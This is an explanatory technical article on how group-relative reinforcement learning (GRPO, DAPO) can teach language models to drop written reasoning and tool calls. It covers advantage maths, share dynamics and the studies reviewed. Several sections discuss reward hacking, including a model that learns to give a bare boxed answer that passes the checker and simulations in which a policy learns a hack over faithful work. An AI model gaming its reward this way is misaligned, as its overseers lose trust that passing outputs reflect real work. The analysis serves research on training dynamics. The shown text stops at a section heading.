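# How group-relative reinforcement learning can teach a model to skip reasoning and tool calls

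## How group-relative training works and what it means to skip steps

Group Relative Policy Optimisation (GRPO) is a reinforcement learning method for language models. The model attempts the same question several times, a checker scores the attempts, and training makes the attempts that scored above the group's average more likely and the rest less likely. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced it for mathematics problems. Developers now also use GRPO and its variants to train models that search the web, run code or inspect images partway through an answer.

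Group-relative training sometimes removes steps. In *Diversity Over Frequency*, Kim, Tan and Kim (2026) took Mini-o3, a model that reads images and can zoom in on parts of them, and trained it further on questions about how objects are arranged in space. The model initially used the zoom in roughly a fifth of its attempts. By the eightieth training step, it did so in about 2% and was answering more questions correctly. The reward depended only on correct answers, so it didn't penalize zooming. This raises the questions of why the model mostly stopped zooming and whether that is a fault.

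### Learning from the final answer

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each position it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a sampling procedure draws one. Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of existing example text. Reinforcement learning needs only a way to score what the model produces, not example text. A rollout is one complete sampled attempt at a question, including the reasoning, any tool calls, their results and the final answer.

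The score is usually an outcome reward, which depends only on whether the final answer is correct. Kang, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Explorative Policy Optimization for Multimodal Agentic Reasoning*, give 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DAPO*, give 1 and −1. They chose a fixed rule over a learned reward model (a second network that predicts how good a response is) because models in training tend to exploit learned scorers. A fixed rule takes little compute and makes it fairly hard for a model to get credit for a wrong answer, but it doesn't measure anything that came before the answer.

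### GRPO step by step

For each question the current model generates a group of $G$ rollouts. Shao and colleagues used 64 per question, Yu and colleagues 16, Kang and colleagues 8. The checker gives rollout $i$ a reward $r_i$, and the rollout's advantage is

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mu}{\sigma}$$

where $\mu$ is the average reward in the group and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of those rewards.

Suppose two of eight rollouts are correct, with rewards of 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct rollout gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each incorrect one about −0.58. If six of the eight are correct, the advantages are +0.58 and −1.73. The rarer outcome therefore gets the advantage of larger magnitude. (Rewards of 1 and −1 lead to the same advantages, because the division removes the scale.) Under a right-or-wrong reward, a group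 that is all correct or all incorrect gives no learning signal, because every reward equals the mean.

The older standard method, Proximal Policy Optimisation (PPO), takes its baseline from a value model, another network that learns to predict the reward and is typically about as large as the one being trained. GRPO uses the group average instead, which saves a lot of memory and computation. However, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), GRPO often needs far more samples per question, because an attempt's advantage is meaningful only in comparison with the other attempts.

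Training then applies the same $A_i$ to every token the model wrote in rollout $i$. It therefore reinforces a pointless tool call in a correct rollout as much as the inference that settled the question, and penalises a useful zoom in an incorrect rollout as much as the arithmetic error that spoiled the answer. Dividing credit and blame among tokens is called credit assignment, and GRPO's method is about as coarse as possible. Shao and colleagues also tried a finer method, process supervision, in which a separate model scores each reasoning step and a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores from its own step onwards. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) still describes fine-grained credit assignment as largely unsolved for long rollouts with many tool calls.

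The update uses only the tokens the model wrote, not the text that tools return. *CriticSearch* (2025), which applies GRPO to a search agent, includes the reasoning, search queries and final answer in the update and masks out the retrieved passages. *What Broke & Why* (2026) explains that without the mask, training would push the model to predict the search engine's output as if that output were the model's own choice.

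The full objective is easiest to read in two parts. Token $t$ of rollout $i$ contributes

$$\ell_{i,t}=\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big]$$

Training tries to make the average contribution as large as possible, averaging first within each rollout and then over the group:

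$$L_i=\frac{\ell_{i,1}+\dots+\ell_{i,T_i}}{T_i},\qquad J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{L_1+\dots+L_G}{G}\right]$$

Here $T_i$ is the number of tokens the model wrote in rollout $i$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over questions and sampled groups. The ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ is the probability the updated model $\pi_\theta$ gives to token $t$, divided by its probability when the rollout was sampled. A ratio above 1 means the token has become more likely.

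The clip limits how far one batch of rollouts can move the model. When $\varepsilon = 0.2$ and a token with a positive advantage has probability 0.5, raising that probability improves the objective only up to 0.6. If the advantage is negative, lowering the probability improves the objective only down to 0.4. The clip only matters when a trainer makes several updates from the same batch. Shao and colleagues made one update per batch, so every ratio was still 1 when they computed the update, and the clip had no effect.

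The term with $\beta$ is the KL penalty, which discourages the model from drifting away from a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, usually a copy from before reinforcement learning began. Shao and colleagues set its strength $\beta$ to 0.04, while Kang and colleagues used 0.001. Yu and colleagues removed the term, arguing that a model learning to reason at length has to move far from where it started. If the reference model calls tools often, the penalty should limit a fall in tool use somewhat, but it has little or no effect when $\beta$ is at or near zero.

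DAPO (Decoupled Clip and Dynamic Sampling Policy Optimisation), the variant that Yu and colleagues built, keeps the group-relative advantage and makes four other changes:

1. The upper clipping limit rises from 0.2 to 0.28. Under the old limit a token with probability 0.01 could climb only to 0.012 per batch, while a token at 0.9 had in effect no ceiling, so likely choices hardened and unlikely ones stayed rare.
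2. The trainer discards groups that are all correct or all incorrect and keeps sampling until mixed groups fill the batch.
3. The loss averages over all tokens in the group at once. GRPO averages within each rollout first, so a token in a 1,000-token rollout carries a tenth of the weight of one in a 100-token rollout. In DAPO the two weigh the same, and, as *HISPO* (2026) notes, longer-than-average responses then get a larger share of the total update.
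4. Rollouts that approach the length limit incur a penalty that grows gradually, where previously the trainer punished every truncated rollout in full.

With these changes, a 32-billion-parameter model scored 50 on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, compared with 30 using plain GRPO. Kim and colleagues used DAPO for the Mini-o3 run.

### What a tool-using rollout looks like

The systems differ in detail, but the set-up of Kang and colleagues is typical. Their model can use a Python interpreter, a web search and an image zoom. It first writes its reasoning between a pair of markers, then writes either a tool call or a final answer inside its own markers. A call is structured text with the tool's name and arguments, which for the zoom are the corners of a rectangle and a label for the object inside it. A program outside the model runs the tool and adds the result to the context; for the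 zoom, this is the enlarged crop. The model then reasons again and can make another call, until it answers or reaches the turn limit, which was three in training.

GRPO treats a tool call like any other text. The model produces the call token by token, and those tokens receive the same advantage as the sentences around them. Calls differ from other text in their effect. Zhang and colleagues separate ordinary text from actions that fetch new information or change something outside the model, and a call is an action in that sense. Calls are also fragile, and Kang and colleagues point out that one wrong indent can make a piece of Python fail.

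Tool use is nearly always optional. After a stretch of reasoning, the model can either call a tool or start its answer, and tool-using and tool-free rollouts diverge at that choice. Designers leave the choice to the model because many questions need no tool and calls take time. *ToolSciVer* (2026), a system that checks scientific claims, uses GRPO to teach a model to decide whether it needs a tool, which one to use, what arguments to pass, and what to do with the result.

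The instructions can still strongly favor tool use. The system prompt of Kang and colleagues requires the model to use Python on images whenever doing so could improve its understanding, and to search when its knowledge falls short. But the reward depends only on whether the answer is correct, so a correct rollout gets the same reward whether or not it follows the prompt.

### Four outcomes that are easy to confuse

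A model can drop its written reasoning and answer with little or no working, which appears in the training logs as falling response length. This can happen even in models that have no tools. The model may still do some of the work internally without writing it down.

A model can also drop tool calls without shortening its reasoning. The tool-use rate, the share of rollouts with at least one call, falls, but the rollouts without calls may still contain pages of reasoning. People use "direct answer" for both skipped reasoning and skipped tool calls, which causes a fair amount of confusion. A collapse to direct answers happens when either kind of skipping spreads during training until the longer route has almost disappeared.

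A model can also keep making tool calls that serve no purpose, and its tool-use rate then looks healthy because those calls are counted too. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026), a study of conversational agents that call tools, found that in one GRPO configuration about 70% of training dialogues contained an exactly repeated tool call. According to the paper, the model repeated a call because nothing in the context recorded that it had failed, and because the model's entropy was low, meaning it nearly always did the same thing in the same situation.

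Finally, the output can become malformed. The answer lacks its markers, the tool call does not parse, or the text turns into repetition and gibberish, which Yu and colleagues often saw in overlong samples. *CIGPO* (2026) describes an extreme case in a GRPO run on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several documents. Format violations spread until every rollout in every group received the minimum reward of −2. Because the rewards within each group were identical, all advantages were zero and so was the loss, which left training unable to correct the problem. By step 200 the model was producing garbled text.

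Malformed calls also make the measured rate of tool use depend on how calls are counted. Kim and colleagues count a rollout as tool-using if it contains the marker that triggers the tool. *PRIOR* (2026), a study of how well tool use survives reinforcement learning, counts only calls that actually run. If a model kept attempting calls at the same rate but more of them failed to parse, its tool-use rate would stay steady by the first measure and fall by the second.

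### When skipping steps is reward hacking

A model that stops doing the work and still collects the reward could obviously be accused of reward hacking. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, first formally defined the term as optimising an imperfect proxy reward in a way that leads to poor performance on the true reward, which captures what the designer wants. A proxy is hackable if it and the true reward rank some pair of policies (ways of behaving) in opposite orders, regardless of the model's intent.

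Their example is a cleaning robot in a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally worth cleaning. If the reward covers only the attic, a robot that cleans the attic scores 1 and a robot that cleans the other two rooms scores 0, although the second has done twice as much good. If the reward covers the attic and the bedroom, a robot that does less good can never score higher than one that does more, even though the reward still leaves out the kitchen. So whether an omission from the reward makes hacking possible depends on how much the omitted thing is worth.

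The same reasoning applies to skipped steps. Suppose one version of a model shows its working and gets 80% of questions right, while another gives only answers and gets 82% right. An outcome reward scores the second version higher. Whether training towards that version is reward hacking depends on what the designer wants, since the models behave the same way regardless. For a designer who wants only correct answers, the change is an efficiency gain that also shortens the output. But a designer who needs a doctor to be able to check the working may be willing to give up far more than two percentage points of accuracy to keep it. In that case, the reward ranks the versions in the wrong order, and training towards bare answers is reward hacking.

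Skipping a step is a fault only if somebody wanted the model to take it. If a zoom shows only what the model could already see in the full image, leaving it out neglects nothing. Some of the literature gives this condition little attention. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) argues that rewarding checkable answers while ignoring how the model reached them opens a gap between the proxy and the real goal. The checker can't distinguish a sound deduction from a lucky guess with invented working, or from an answer that ignores the image and fills in details from language patterns. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) likewise lists under-investment in unmeasured qualities as one kind of reward hacking.

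In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw and colleagues (2024) count behaviour as hacking only if its true reward is lower than a base policy's. In their traffic example, a reward for average speed leads self-driving cars to block the on-ramps so that the highway flows freely, which is worse overall than ordinary human driving. For skipped steps, the natural base policy is the model before reinforcement learning. If correct answers on the tested questions are all that matters, Mini-o3 without its zoom does at least as well as that base policy, so its behaviour doesn't count as hacking.

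If accuracy falls on the training questions themselves, the proxy has fallen too, so the model has not exploited anything. The training has simply failed, as it did in the HotpotQA run.

Experiments can partly answer whether the steps add anything. The *PRIOR* experiments give no reward for tool use, so any change in tool use comes from optimising final success. They also test models both with the tools available and with the tools removed. Comparing accuracy between rollouts that used a tool and those that did not is much weaker evidence, because the model chooses when to call a tool. It may well do so on the harder questions, which would make a useful tool look harmful.

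## Why training favours one way of answering over another

GRPO with an outcome reward has no term for tool use, so any push towards or away from tools must come from how the rollouts in a group compare. Suppose eight rollouts attempt one question. Three call a tool, and one of them is right. The other five answer directly, which here means without a tool call, however much they reason. Four of them are right.

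Five of the eight rollouts are correct, so the mean reward is 0.625 and the standard deviation is 0.484. Each correct rollout gets an advantage of +0.77 and each wrong one gets −1.29. Summed before rounding, the advantages total −1.81 for the three tool-using rollouts and +1.81 for the five direct ones. The two totals always cancel because the advantages in a group sum to zero.

The routes diverge at one token, where the model writes either the marker that opens a tool call or the marker that opens its answer. That token gets the same advantage as the rest of its rollout. The update reinforces the one successful call, but the two failures outweigh it, so a call becomes less likely regardless of why those two rollouts failed.

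### How the tool-use rate moves

Let $p$ be the share of rollouts that use a tool, $s_T$ their success rate and $s_D$ the success rate of direct answers. The average reward is $p s_T+(1-p)s_D$. Subtracting it from each route's success rate gives the expected advantages, before any division by the standard deviation:

$$\bar A_T=(1-p)(s_T-s_D),\qquad \bar A_D=-p\,(s_T-s_D)$$

In the group of eight, $\bar A_T$ is 0.625 × (0.333 − 0.8), or about −0.29. (If $s_T$ and $s_D$ are the model's underlying success rates rather than the rates in one group, both values are multiplied by $(G-1)/G$, because each rollout is part of the mean it is compared with.) Only the difference in success rates matters, so training favours direct answers if they work 75% of the time and the tool works 70% of the time, but favours the tool if it works 10% of the time and direct answers work 5% of the time.

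How fast $p$ then moves depends on how an update turns advantages into probabilities. The simplest assumption comes from evolutionary biology, where a type's share of the population grows in proportion to its current share times its edge over the average. This is the replicator equation:

$$\frac{dp}{dt}=p(1-p)(s_T-s_D)$$

Here $t$ is the amount of training. A neural network, however, doesn't adjust probabilities directly. It adjusts scores, and a softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. If a single score $z$ controls the choice, so that $p=1/(1+e^{-z})$, then a plain gradient step moves $z$ at the rate $p(1-p)(s_T-s_D)$. Since $p$ itself changes by $p(1-p)$ per unit of $z$, the factor comes in twice:

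$$\frac{dp}{dt}=\big[p(1-p)\big]^2(s_T-s_D)$$

Both forms give the same direction and differ only in speed. Neither is exact for a real model, which has billions of parameters and many places where it could call a tool.

Some evidence suggests that equations of this kind work outside toy examples. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses the checkpoint from supervised fine-tuning to predict how behaviours change during reinforcement learning. A behaviour's prevalence at that checkpoint helped with prediction, but could still change dramatically during training. Combining prevalence with the behaviour's advantage under the reward gave more accurate predictions, using one learning constant fitted to a single run. The behaviours were relevant to alignment and were not tool calls. The report is also a little inconsistent about which form it uses. It gives the gain in a behaviour's log-weight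 as share times mean advantage, which is the softmax form if the weights feed a softmax, but its formula for the growth of average reward follows from the replicator form. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) also derives replicator-like dynamics, for individual rollouts that share one strategy.

### Rare routes and luck

The model is slow to learn a route it seldom takes, even if that route is the better one. The table gives how fast $p$ changes per unit of difference in success.

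| Tool-use rate | Replicator form | Softmax form |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.250 | 0.0625 |
| 20% | 0.160 | 0.0256 |
| 10% | 0.090 | 0.0081 |
| 2% | 0.020 | 0.0004 |

If using tools is better by a constant margin, a tool-use rate that starts at 2% takes 2.8 times as long to reach 50% as one that starts at 20% under the replicator form, and 8.7 times as long under the softmax form. A decline slows near zero for the same reason, so a falling tool-use rate should flatten out there.

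Those are averages, but training works from samples. At a tool-use rate of 2%, about 85% of groups of eight contain no rollout that uses a tool, compared with 72% of groups of 16 and 27% of groups of 64. When every rollout in a group answers directly, the advantages cancel at the choice between answering directly and calling a tool, and the group provides no information about whether a call would have helped.

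The starting policy can matter even when two ways of answering are equally good. Geodesic, a research group, simulated a softmax policy with three actions, two of which earned the same high reward while the third earned less. The two good actions always have the same advantage, but the update is proportional to probability times advantage, so the more common one gets the larger update and its lead grows until it dominates.

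The effect on tool use is large. Suppose that initially 10% of rollouts call a tool, 30% answer directly and 60% are malformed, and that both well-formed routes always give the right answer. In the softmax model, by the time training has cut malformed output to 1%, direct answers make up 95% of rollouts and tool calls 4%. The tool-use rate has more than halved, even though well-formed calls always led to the right answer. Under the replicator form, tool calls and direct answers would keep their one-to-three ratio and end up at roughly 25% and 74%. The rich-get-richer effect therefore depends on the softmax assumption, and Geodesic lists other parametrisations as an open question.

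Geodesic also tested unequal rewards, giving 1 for a hack that always passes the check and 0.8 for doing the task faithfully. When both started out equally likely, the policy learned the hack. When the hack started out rare enough, the policy learned the faithful method first and moved to the hack only after much more training. By the same logic, a model that almost never calls its tools could settle on direct answers for a long time, even if using tools would earn a higher reward. With exact gradients, the policy in Geodesic's setup always reaches the highest-reward action eventually, but a real run may well stop before then.

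Luck alone can also remove one of two equally good routes. For example, a group might contain four tool-using and four direct rollouts, where each route is right half the time in the long run. If three of the tool-using rollouts succeed and only one direct rollout does, the advantages total +2 for tool use and −2 for direct answers, and the tool-use rate rises. Another group could just as easily lower it. Because the routes are equally good, training doesn't tend to return the rate to its starting value, so it drifts. If it drifts close to zero, tool calls become so rare in the samples that the rate may not recover before the run ends.

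Geodesic's simulations show this wandering. Twenty runs started from the same point, with the two best actions equally likely, and ended with very different mixes of actions. The final mixes varied more with smaller batches and a higher learning rate. The simulated update matches GRPO when the trainer makes one update per batch and skips the division by the standard deviation.

The evidence on luck is thinner for real language models. Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, ran GRPO 60 times on one small model, Qwen3.5-2B, with the same prompts in the same order. The resulting models differed widely. Some claimed to have feelings, one became a party loyalist, and another produced hyphenated word salad. However, half the runs used a different grading prompt, and the model graded its own answers, so a chance shift in its character also shifted its reward. A fixed checker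 of right and wrong answers removes that feedback, and probably much of the divergence.

So far $s_T$ and $s_D$ have stayed constant, but a real model gets better at what it practises. *Physics of RL* describes a toy model that includes this improvement. The toy model is about whether a model comes to reason explicitly about its reward, but the mathematics fits any two ways of answering. Each way has a skill level, which rises faster when more rollouts use that way. One way can win by starting out more successful, or by improving fast enough to overtake its rival before losing too much of its share of rollouts. A tool that the model handles clumsily at first can only win by improving fast, and it gets less practice whenever its share falls. *Physics of RL* warns against taking the details too seriously, since the toy model assumes, for example, that getting better at one way of answering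 never helps with the other.

### Does GRPO prefer short answers?

Length doesn't appear in GRPO's advantage, so two correct rollouts in the same group get the same advantage whether they run to 50 tokens or 5,000. The popular explanation that reasoning and tool calls disappear because GRPO favours short answers is therefore wrong if taken literally. Length can lower a rollout's reward if the rollout hits the length limit before it reaches an answer, or if the designer adds a length penalty, as in DAPO. In both cases the long route scores worse, which the share equation already covers.

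GRPO divides each token's weight by the length of its rollout, so the single token that determines whether the model answers directly or uses tools counts for more in a short direct answer than in a long tool-using rollout.

To see what this does, suppose every tool-using rollout has length $L_T$ and every direct answer length $L_D$. The score $z$ that controls the choice then moves at the rate

$$\frac{dz}{dt}=p(1-p)(s_T-s_D)\left[\frac{1-p}{L_T}+\frac{p}{L_D}\right]$$

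The bracket is always positive, so the lengths change the size of the push but not its direction. In the group of eight, with $p=0.375$, the bracket is 0.001 if both routes take 1,000 tokens. If direct answers take 100, it rises to about 0.0044, and the model moves away from tools 4.4 times as fast. In this simple model, short direct answers magnify the effect of a difference in success, but if the two routes are equally successful, $s_T-s_D$ is zero and so is the push, whatever the lengths.

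That conclusion assumes that length depends only on the route. Suppose instead that both routes are right half the time, but only the tool-using route varies in length. Direct answers always take 100 tokens, while tool-using rollouts take 500 when they are right and 1,500 when they are wrong, because the model keeps retrying a failed call. Half of all rollouts are right, so the advantages are +1 for right answers and −1 for wrong ones. The weighted advantages for direct answers, +1/100 and −1/100, cancel. For tool-using rollouts, +1/500 outweighs −1/1,500, so length weighting creates a preference for tools, the longer route.

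This second effect was central to an influential 2025 criticism by Zichen Liu and colleagues. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, they pointed out that dividing by length rewards brevity among correct responses but also dilutes the penalty on long wrong ones. They wanted to explain why responses, especially wrong ones, grew longer during training, which is the reverse of the problem here. Their corrected method, Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO Done Right"), divides by a constant instead.

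Dr. GRPO also drops the division by the standard deviation, because that division gives extra weight to questions the model almost always or almost never gets right. This weighting can affect tool use. If seven of eight rollouts are right and the one failure used a tool, that rollout gets an advantage of −2.65, about twice the penalty for a failure in the group with five right. A model that is already good at a set of questions is therefore penalised heavily for an occasional failed call. DAPO also avoids dividing by each rollout's length, but plain GRPO, which does divide by it, is still in use.

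### Questions that give no signal

Only a mixed group can move the tool-use rate in this way. In *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization*, He, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured how often groups have identical rewards when models train on mathematics problems. They call this advantage collapse, which is different from a collapse to direct answers. The rate was 28–45% across models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Loss and accuracy curves can look normal during advantage collapse.

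In 245 training runs, the rate early in training explained about 62% of the variance in final accuracy. This makes the rate a useful warning sign, but it is weak evidence that the lost signal causes the poor result. The runs also differed in model size, question difficulty and group size, and a small model on hard questions will have many all-wrong groups and low final accuracy anyway.

Questions of middling difficulty therefore have the most influence on which route the model learns to take. On easy questions both routes succeed, so using the tool earns no extra reward. On very hard questions a tool may be the only way to succeed, but its use isn't reinforced until some rollout uses it well. If 1% of rollouts succeed, about 92% of groups of eight contain no success. A lone success in a group of eight has a large advantage, +2.65, but may take a long time to appear. Meanwhile, questions of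 middling difficulty can teach the model to answer directly, and that habit can spread to other questions because the model uses the same parameters for all of them.

DAPO discards uninformative groups, in which the rollouts are all wrong or all correct. He et al. tried to learn from these groups by adding invented rewards when computing the mean and standard deviation. In an all-wrong group, the invented rewards are slightly positive, so every real rollout falls below the mean and gets a negative advantage. In an all-correct group, the invented rewards are lower than the real ones, so every real rollout gets a positive advantage. The method cut advantage collapse by 58–63% relative to GRPO and raised accuracy by 4–6 percentage points.

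If every rollout in a group has the same advantage, that advantage doesn't indicate which route is better. A model that normally answers directly in four rollouts out of eight might happen to do so in six. If all eight are correct and get the same positive advantage, the update pushes the model towards direct answers only because it happened to sample more of them. These pushes cancel on average, but they add to the random drift in how often the model answers directly.

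### Comparing like with like

In *ARC*, Tong, Tan and colleagues (2026) question whether rollouts that behave differently should be compared in the same group. They train agents that talk to users, for instance in customer service. Such an agent might answer directly, ask for a missing detail, give progress updates while its tools run, or check before it does something irreversible. Several of these can be reasonable in the same situation. A learned reward model may still give one style higher scores, and in a mixed group that difference becomes part of the advantage.

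Suppose a reward model adds 0.1 to every direct answer, regardless of quality. In a mixed group, this has the same effect as raising $s_D$ by 0.1, so training shifts the model towards direct answers. If every rollout in the group is a direct answer, the extra 0.1 also raises the group mean by 0.1 and cancels out.

ARC (Advantage Regularization via Conditioning) compares rollouts only with others sampled under the same strategy instruction. Before training, two language models label each example with one plausible strategy out of four, and human annotators settle the unclear cases. During training, the system prompt tells the model which strategy to use. After training, the model no longer receives this instruction and picks its own strategy. The full method also includes a hybrid reward and a term that keeps entropy up. Tong and colleagues report substantial gains on τ-bench and its successor,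 which test tool use in conversations. The instructions mattered during training, but the trained model did best without them.

The theoretical argument for conditioning on the strategy is that it reduces noise. The variance of rewards in a mixed group comes partly from differences within each strategy and partly from differences between strategies, and conditioning removes the second part, which is about 22% of the total in the group of eight. When that group is split by strategy, the three tool-using rollouts have a mean reward of 0.333. The correct one then gets an advantage of +1.41 instead of +0.77, and the wrong ones get −0.71 instead of −1.29, which gives the model a clearer signal about how to use the tool well.

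Within-strategy groups, which compare answers only with others that took the same route, don't teach the model whether to use a tool. The advantages within each route sum to zero, so there is no net push towards either route. The 22% that ARC treats as noise contains the difference in success between routes. Removing it is sensible when the reward model is biased, but a checker that only marks answers right or wrong has no stylistic bias to remove. If direct answers are more accurate, the model needs the comparison between routes to learn that. Within-strategy groups would stop a tool from disappearing while the model is still learning to use it well, but they would also preserve a useless tool. After training, the model's choice of route would depend mostly on what it learned from the labelled examples.

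### Tool use as a trait

The right-hand side of the replicator equation, $p(1-p)(s_T-s_D)$, is also the covariance between using a tool and getting the reward. *Steepest Paths First* (2026) proves that this covariance, measured in a batch of rollouts, can give the wrong sign for the change in the tool-use rate. The covariance gives equal weight to every difference between rollouts, but a gradient step changes some features of the model's behaviour much more readily than others. Changes in those features can move a trait in the opposite direction to its overall covariance with reward.

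Suppose that in half of all rollouts the model becomes sure of its answer, gives it directly and is right 90% of the time. In the other half it gets stuck, then calls a tool half the time. When stuck, it is right 40% of the time with the call and 20% without. Across all rollouts, those with a tool call are right 40% of the time and those without are right 67% of the time, so the share equation predicts that tool use will decline. But a stuck model is more likely to be right if it calls the tool, so training pushes it towards the call at that point. Training also pushes the model to get stuck less often, which lowers the tool-use rate because fewer rollouts reach the point where it might call the tool. Whether the overall rate rises or falls depends on which is easier to change: how often the model gets stuck, or how often it calls the tool once stuck.

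In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues, including co-authors at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduce Trait Selection Decomposition. This formal framework quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and they report that it holds up empirically across reinforcement learning pipelines. They are mainly concerned with misaligned traits, which they hope to prevent by finding the pressure responsible.

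Tool use is convenient to study in this way because a program can count calls. Mini-o3 mostly stopped zooming, and several causes may have contributed. Zooms may have done worse than direct answers at the same point in a rollout, the model may have got stuck less often, or the change may have spilled over from other questions where zooming wasted time. It would be useful to know how much each cause contributed, because the remedies differ. Better crops would help with the first, and a more varied set of training questions might help with the spillover. If the model zooms less because it gets stuck less often, nothing needs fixing.

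## Language models without tools that drop their working

A model without tools can skip only its written reasoning, so its collapses are the simplest to follow. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports an extreme case. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which come from an automatic checker.) The researchers used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model, on copies of a single problem. Over 58 steps, its average response shrank from 510.7 tokens to 45.7, with most of the drop in the first 20 steps. The model had learned to give a final answer with almost no working.

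The model also got worse at mathematics. Its accuracy fell from 65.0% to 48.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, and from 39.8% to 25.3% on problems from the AMC, a school competition. Its responses got shorter before its accuracy fell, so a drop in length can serve as an early warning.

### How one geometry problem did it

The problem involves two parallel lines, an angle labelled 130° and a right angle, and its answer is 40. A proper solution has to use the parallel lines, but 130 − 90 is also 40, so a model could easily get the right answer without working out why it is right. One rollout contained only a boxed 40. It earned the full reward because the checker grades only the boxed answer.

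The problem came from a set of problems that the starting model failed in all eight attempts. When only one response in a group is correct, it gets a large advantage. If that response gives just the answer and the failed ones include working, the update makes direct answers more likely and working less likely. Direct answers do succeed more often on this problem, although they succeed less often in mathematics generally. Every batch contains only this problem, so no other question counteracts this effect, and the model can memorise the answer.

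The researchers call this reward hacking. It fits Laidlaw and colleagues' definition if the goal is general mathematical ability, because the model ended up worse than it started.

The collapse wasn't typical, however. The researchers ran the one-problem experiment on ten easy, ten medium and ten hard problems. The starting model had solved the easy ones in all eight attempts, the medium ones in some and the hard ones in none. It scored 64.0% on MATH-500. After training, it scored between 65.0% and 68.6% with an easy problem, between 64.6% and 72.0% with a medium one, and between 48.0% and 71.4% with a hard one. Three of the ten hard runs never earned a reward. The other seven ended with near-perfect scores on the problem used for training, but three of them lowered the MATH-500 score and four raised it.

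Easy problems are probably safer because the model's usual working already succeeds on them about 80% of the time, so most of the rollouts that training reinforces contain working. On a hard problem, the few successes may come from any source, including luck, and training reinforces whatever produced them.

### Easy, medium and hard problems in bulk

The researchers also trained three models on whole sets of easy, medium or hard problems. The table gives average accuracy, in per cent, over five mathematics benchmarks.

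| Training problems | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 30.9 | 36.1 | 21.3 |
| Easy | 33.6 | 43.0 | 20.8 |
| Medium | 38.1 | 47.6 | 21.3 |
| Hard | 31.9 | 35.5 | 19.7 |
| All | 37.6 | 46.7 | 20.8 |

Training on medium problems worked best, as expected if mixed groups provide the learning signal. But it beat training on the full dataset by less than a point in each case, and no training set improved the DeepSeek model.

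The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to see what changed inside the models. It breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of features, each active on only a few tokens. Training on easy problems strengthened a feature that fires on the equals sign in expressions like 4 · 2 = 8, and another that fires at the start of statements like "There are 9 such numbers". The researchers interpret this as a push towards immediate answers, and responses got shorter. Medium problems strengthened features for active steps such as substituting and simplifying. Hard problems strengthened features for filler words such as "therefore" and "is", and usually made responses longer, though the geometry run was an exception.

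This evidence is suggestive at best, because the researchers infer what a feature means from the tokens that activate it. A stronger test would switch off the "immediate answer" features and check whether the working comes back. Training on easy problems didn't lower MATH-500 accuracy in any of the ten single-problem runs, so a mild push towards quick answers can be harmless.

The study proposes two remedies for hard problems. The first rewrites each problem backwards. For example, one problem gives the equation x² − mx + 2 = 0 and asks for a quantity q, which equals 9/2. The rewritten version replaces the 2 with an unknown z, gives q = 9/2 and asks for z. Applying two templates to each number in a problem turns one hard question into several that the model is more likely to solve at least some of the time.

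The second remedy, Reasoning Feature-Guided Optimization (RFGO), uses the sparse autoencoder during training. It multiplies each token's update by a factor between 0.8 and 1.2, depending on how far the reasoning features in that sentence and later ones have moved from the reference model. When all rewards in a group are equal, it replaces them with

$$R_i^{\text{RFGO}}=\frac{1}{T_i}\sum_{t}\sum_{j}\omega_j\,z_{i,t,j}$$

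where $z_{i,t,j}$ is the activation of reasoning feature $j$ at token $t$ and $\omega_j$ reflects how closely that feature is tied to reasoning. A group with no mixed outcomes then still ranks its rollouts, by how much reasoning-like activity they contain. As the researchers point out, this could reward text that only resembles reasoning, which is why they keep the checker's verdict wherever it distinguishes between rollouts.

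In the study's main comparison, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averages 36.9% with backward rewrites and 38.4% with RFGO, against 36.7% for ordinary training on the full dataset. The evidence for these gains is weak. The detailed results list full-data training at 37.6%, which would put backward rewrites behind it. The row for ordinary training on hard problems also repeats the untrained model's scores. Most of RFGO's lead comes from AIME 2024, where it solved five of 30 problems instead of three. Neither experiment used the geometry problem on its own, so it's unclear whether either remedy would have prevented that collapse.

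### One token that chooses the mode

Some models can either reason at length or answer quickly, and their first token determines which. A cold start trains the model in both modes, usually on a long and a short response to each question. Reinforcement learning then trains it to choose a mode for each question. This choice has a single measurable probability, so the share equation from the previous section applies almost literally, with $p$ as the probability of the token that starts long reasoning. In a collapse, $p$ goes to 0 or 1 on nearly every question.

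A direct answer in this setting is a response in the short mode, which may still contain plenty of working. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025) tested Qwen3-8B, which has both modes, on AIME 2024. With thinking off, the model still wrote an average of 4,062 tokens per problem and got 24% right, compared with 11,394 tokens and 63% with thinking on.

### Runs that pay extra for short answers

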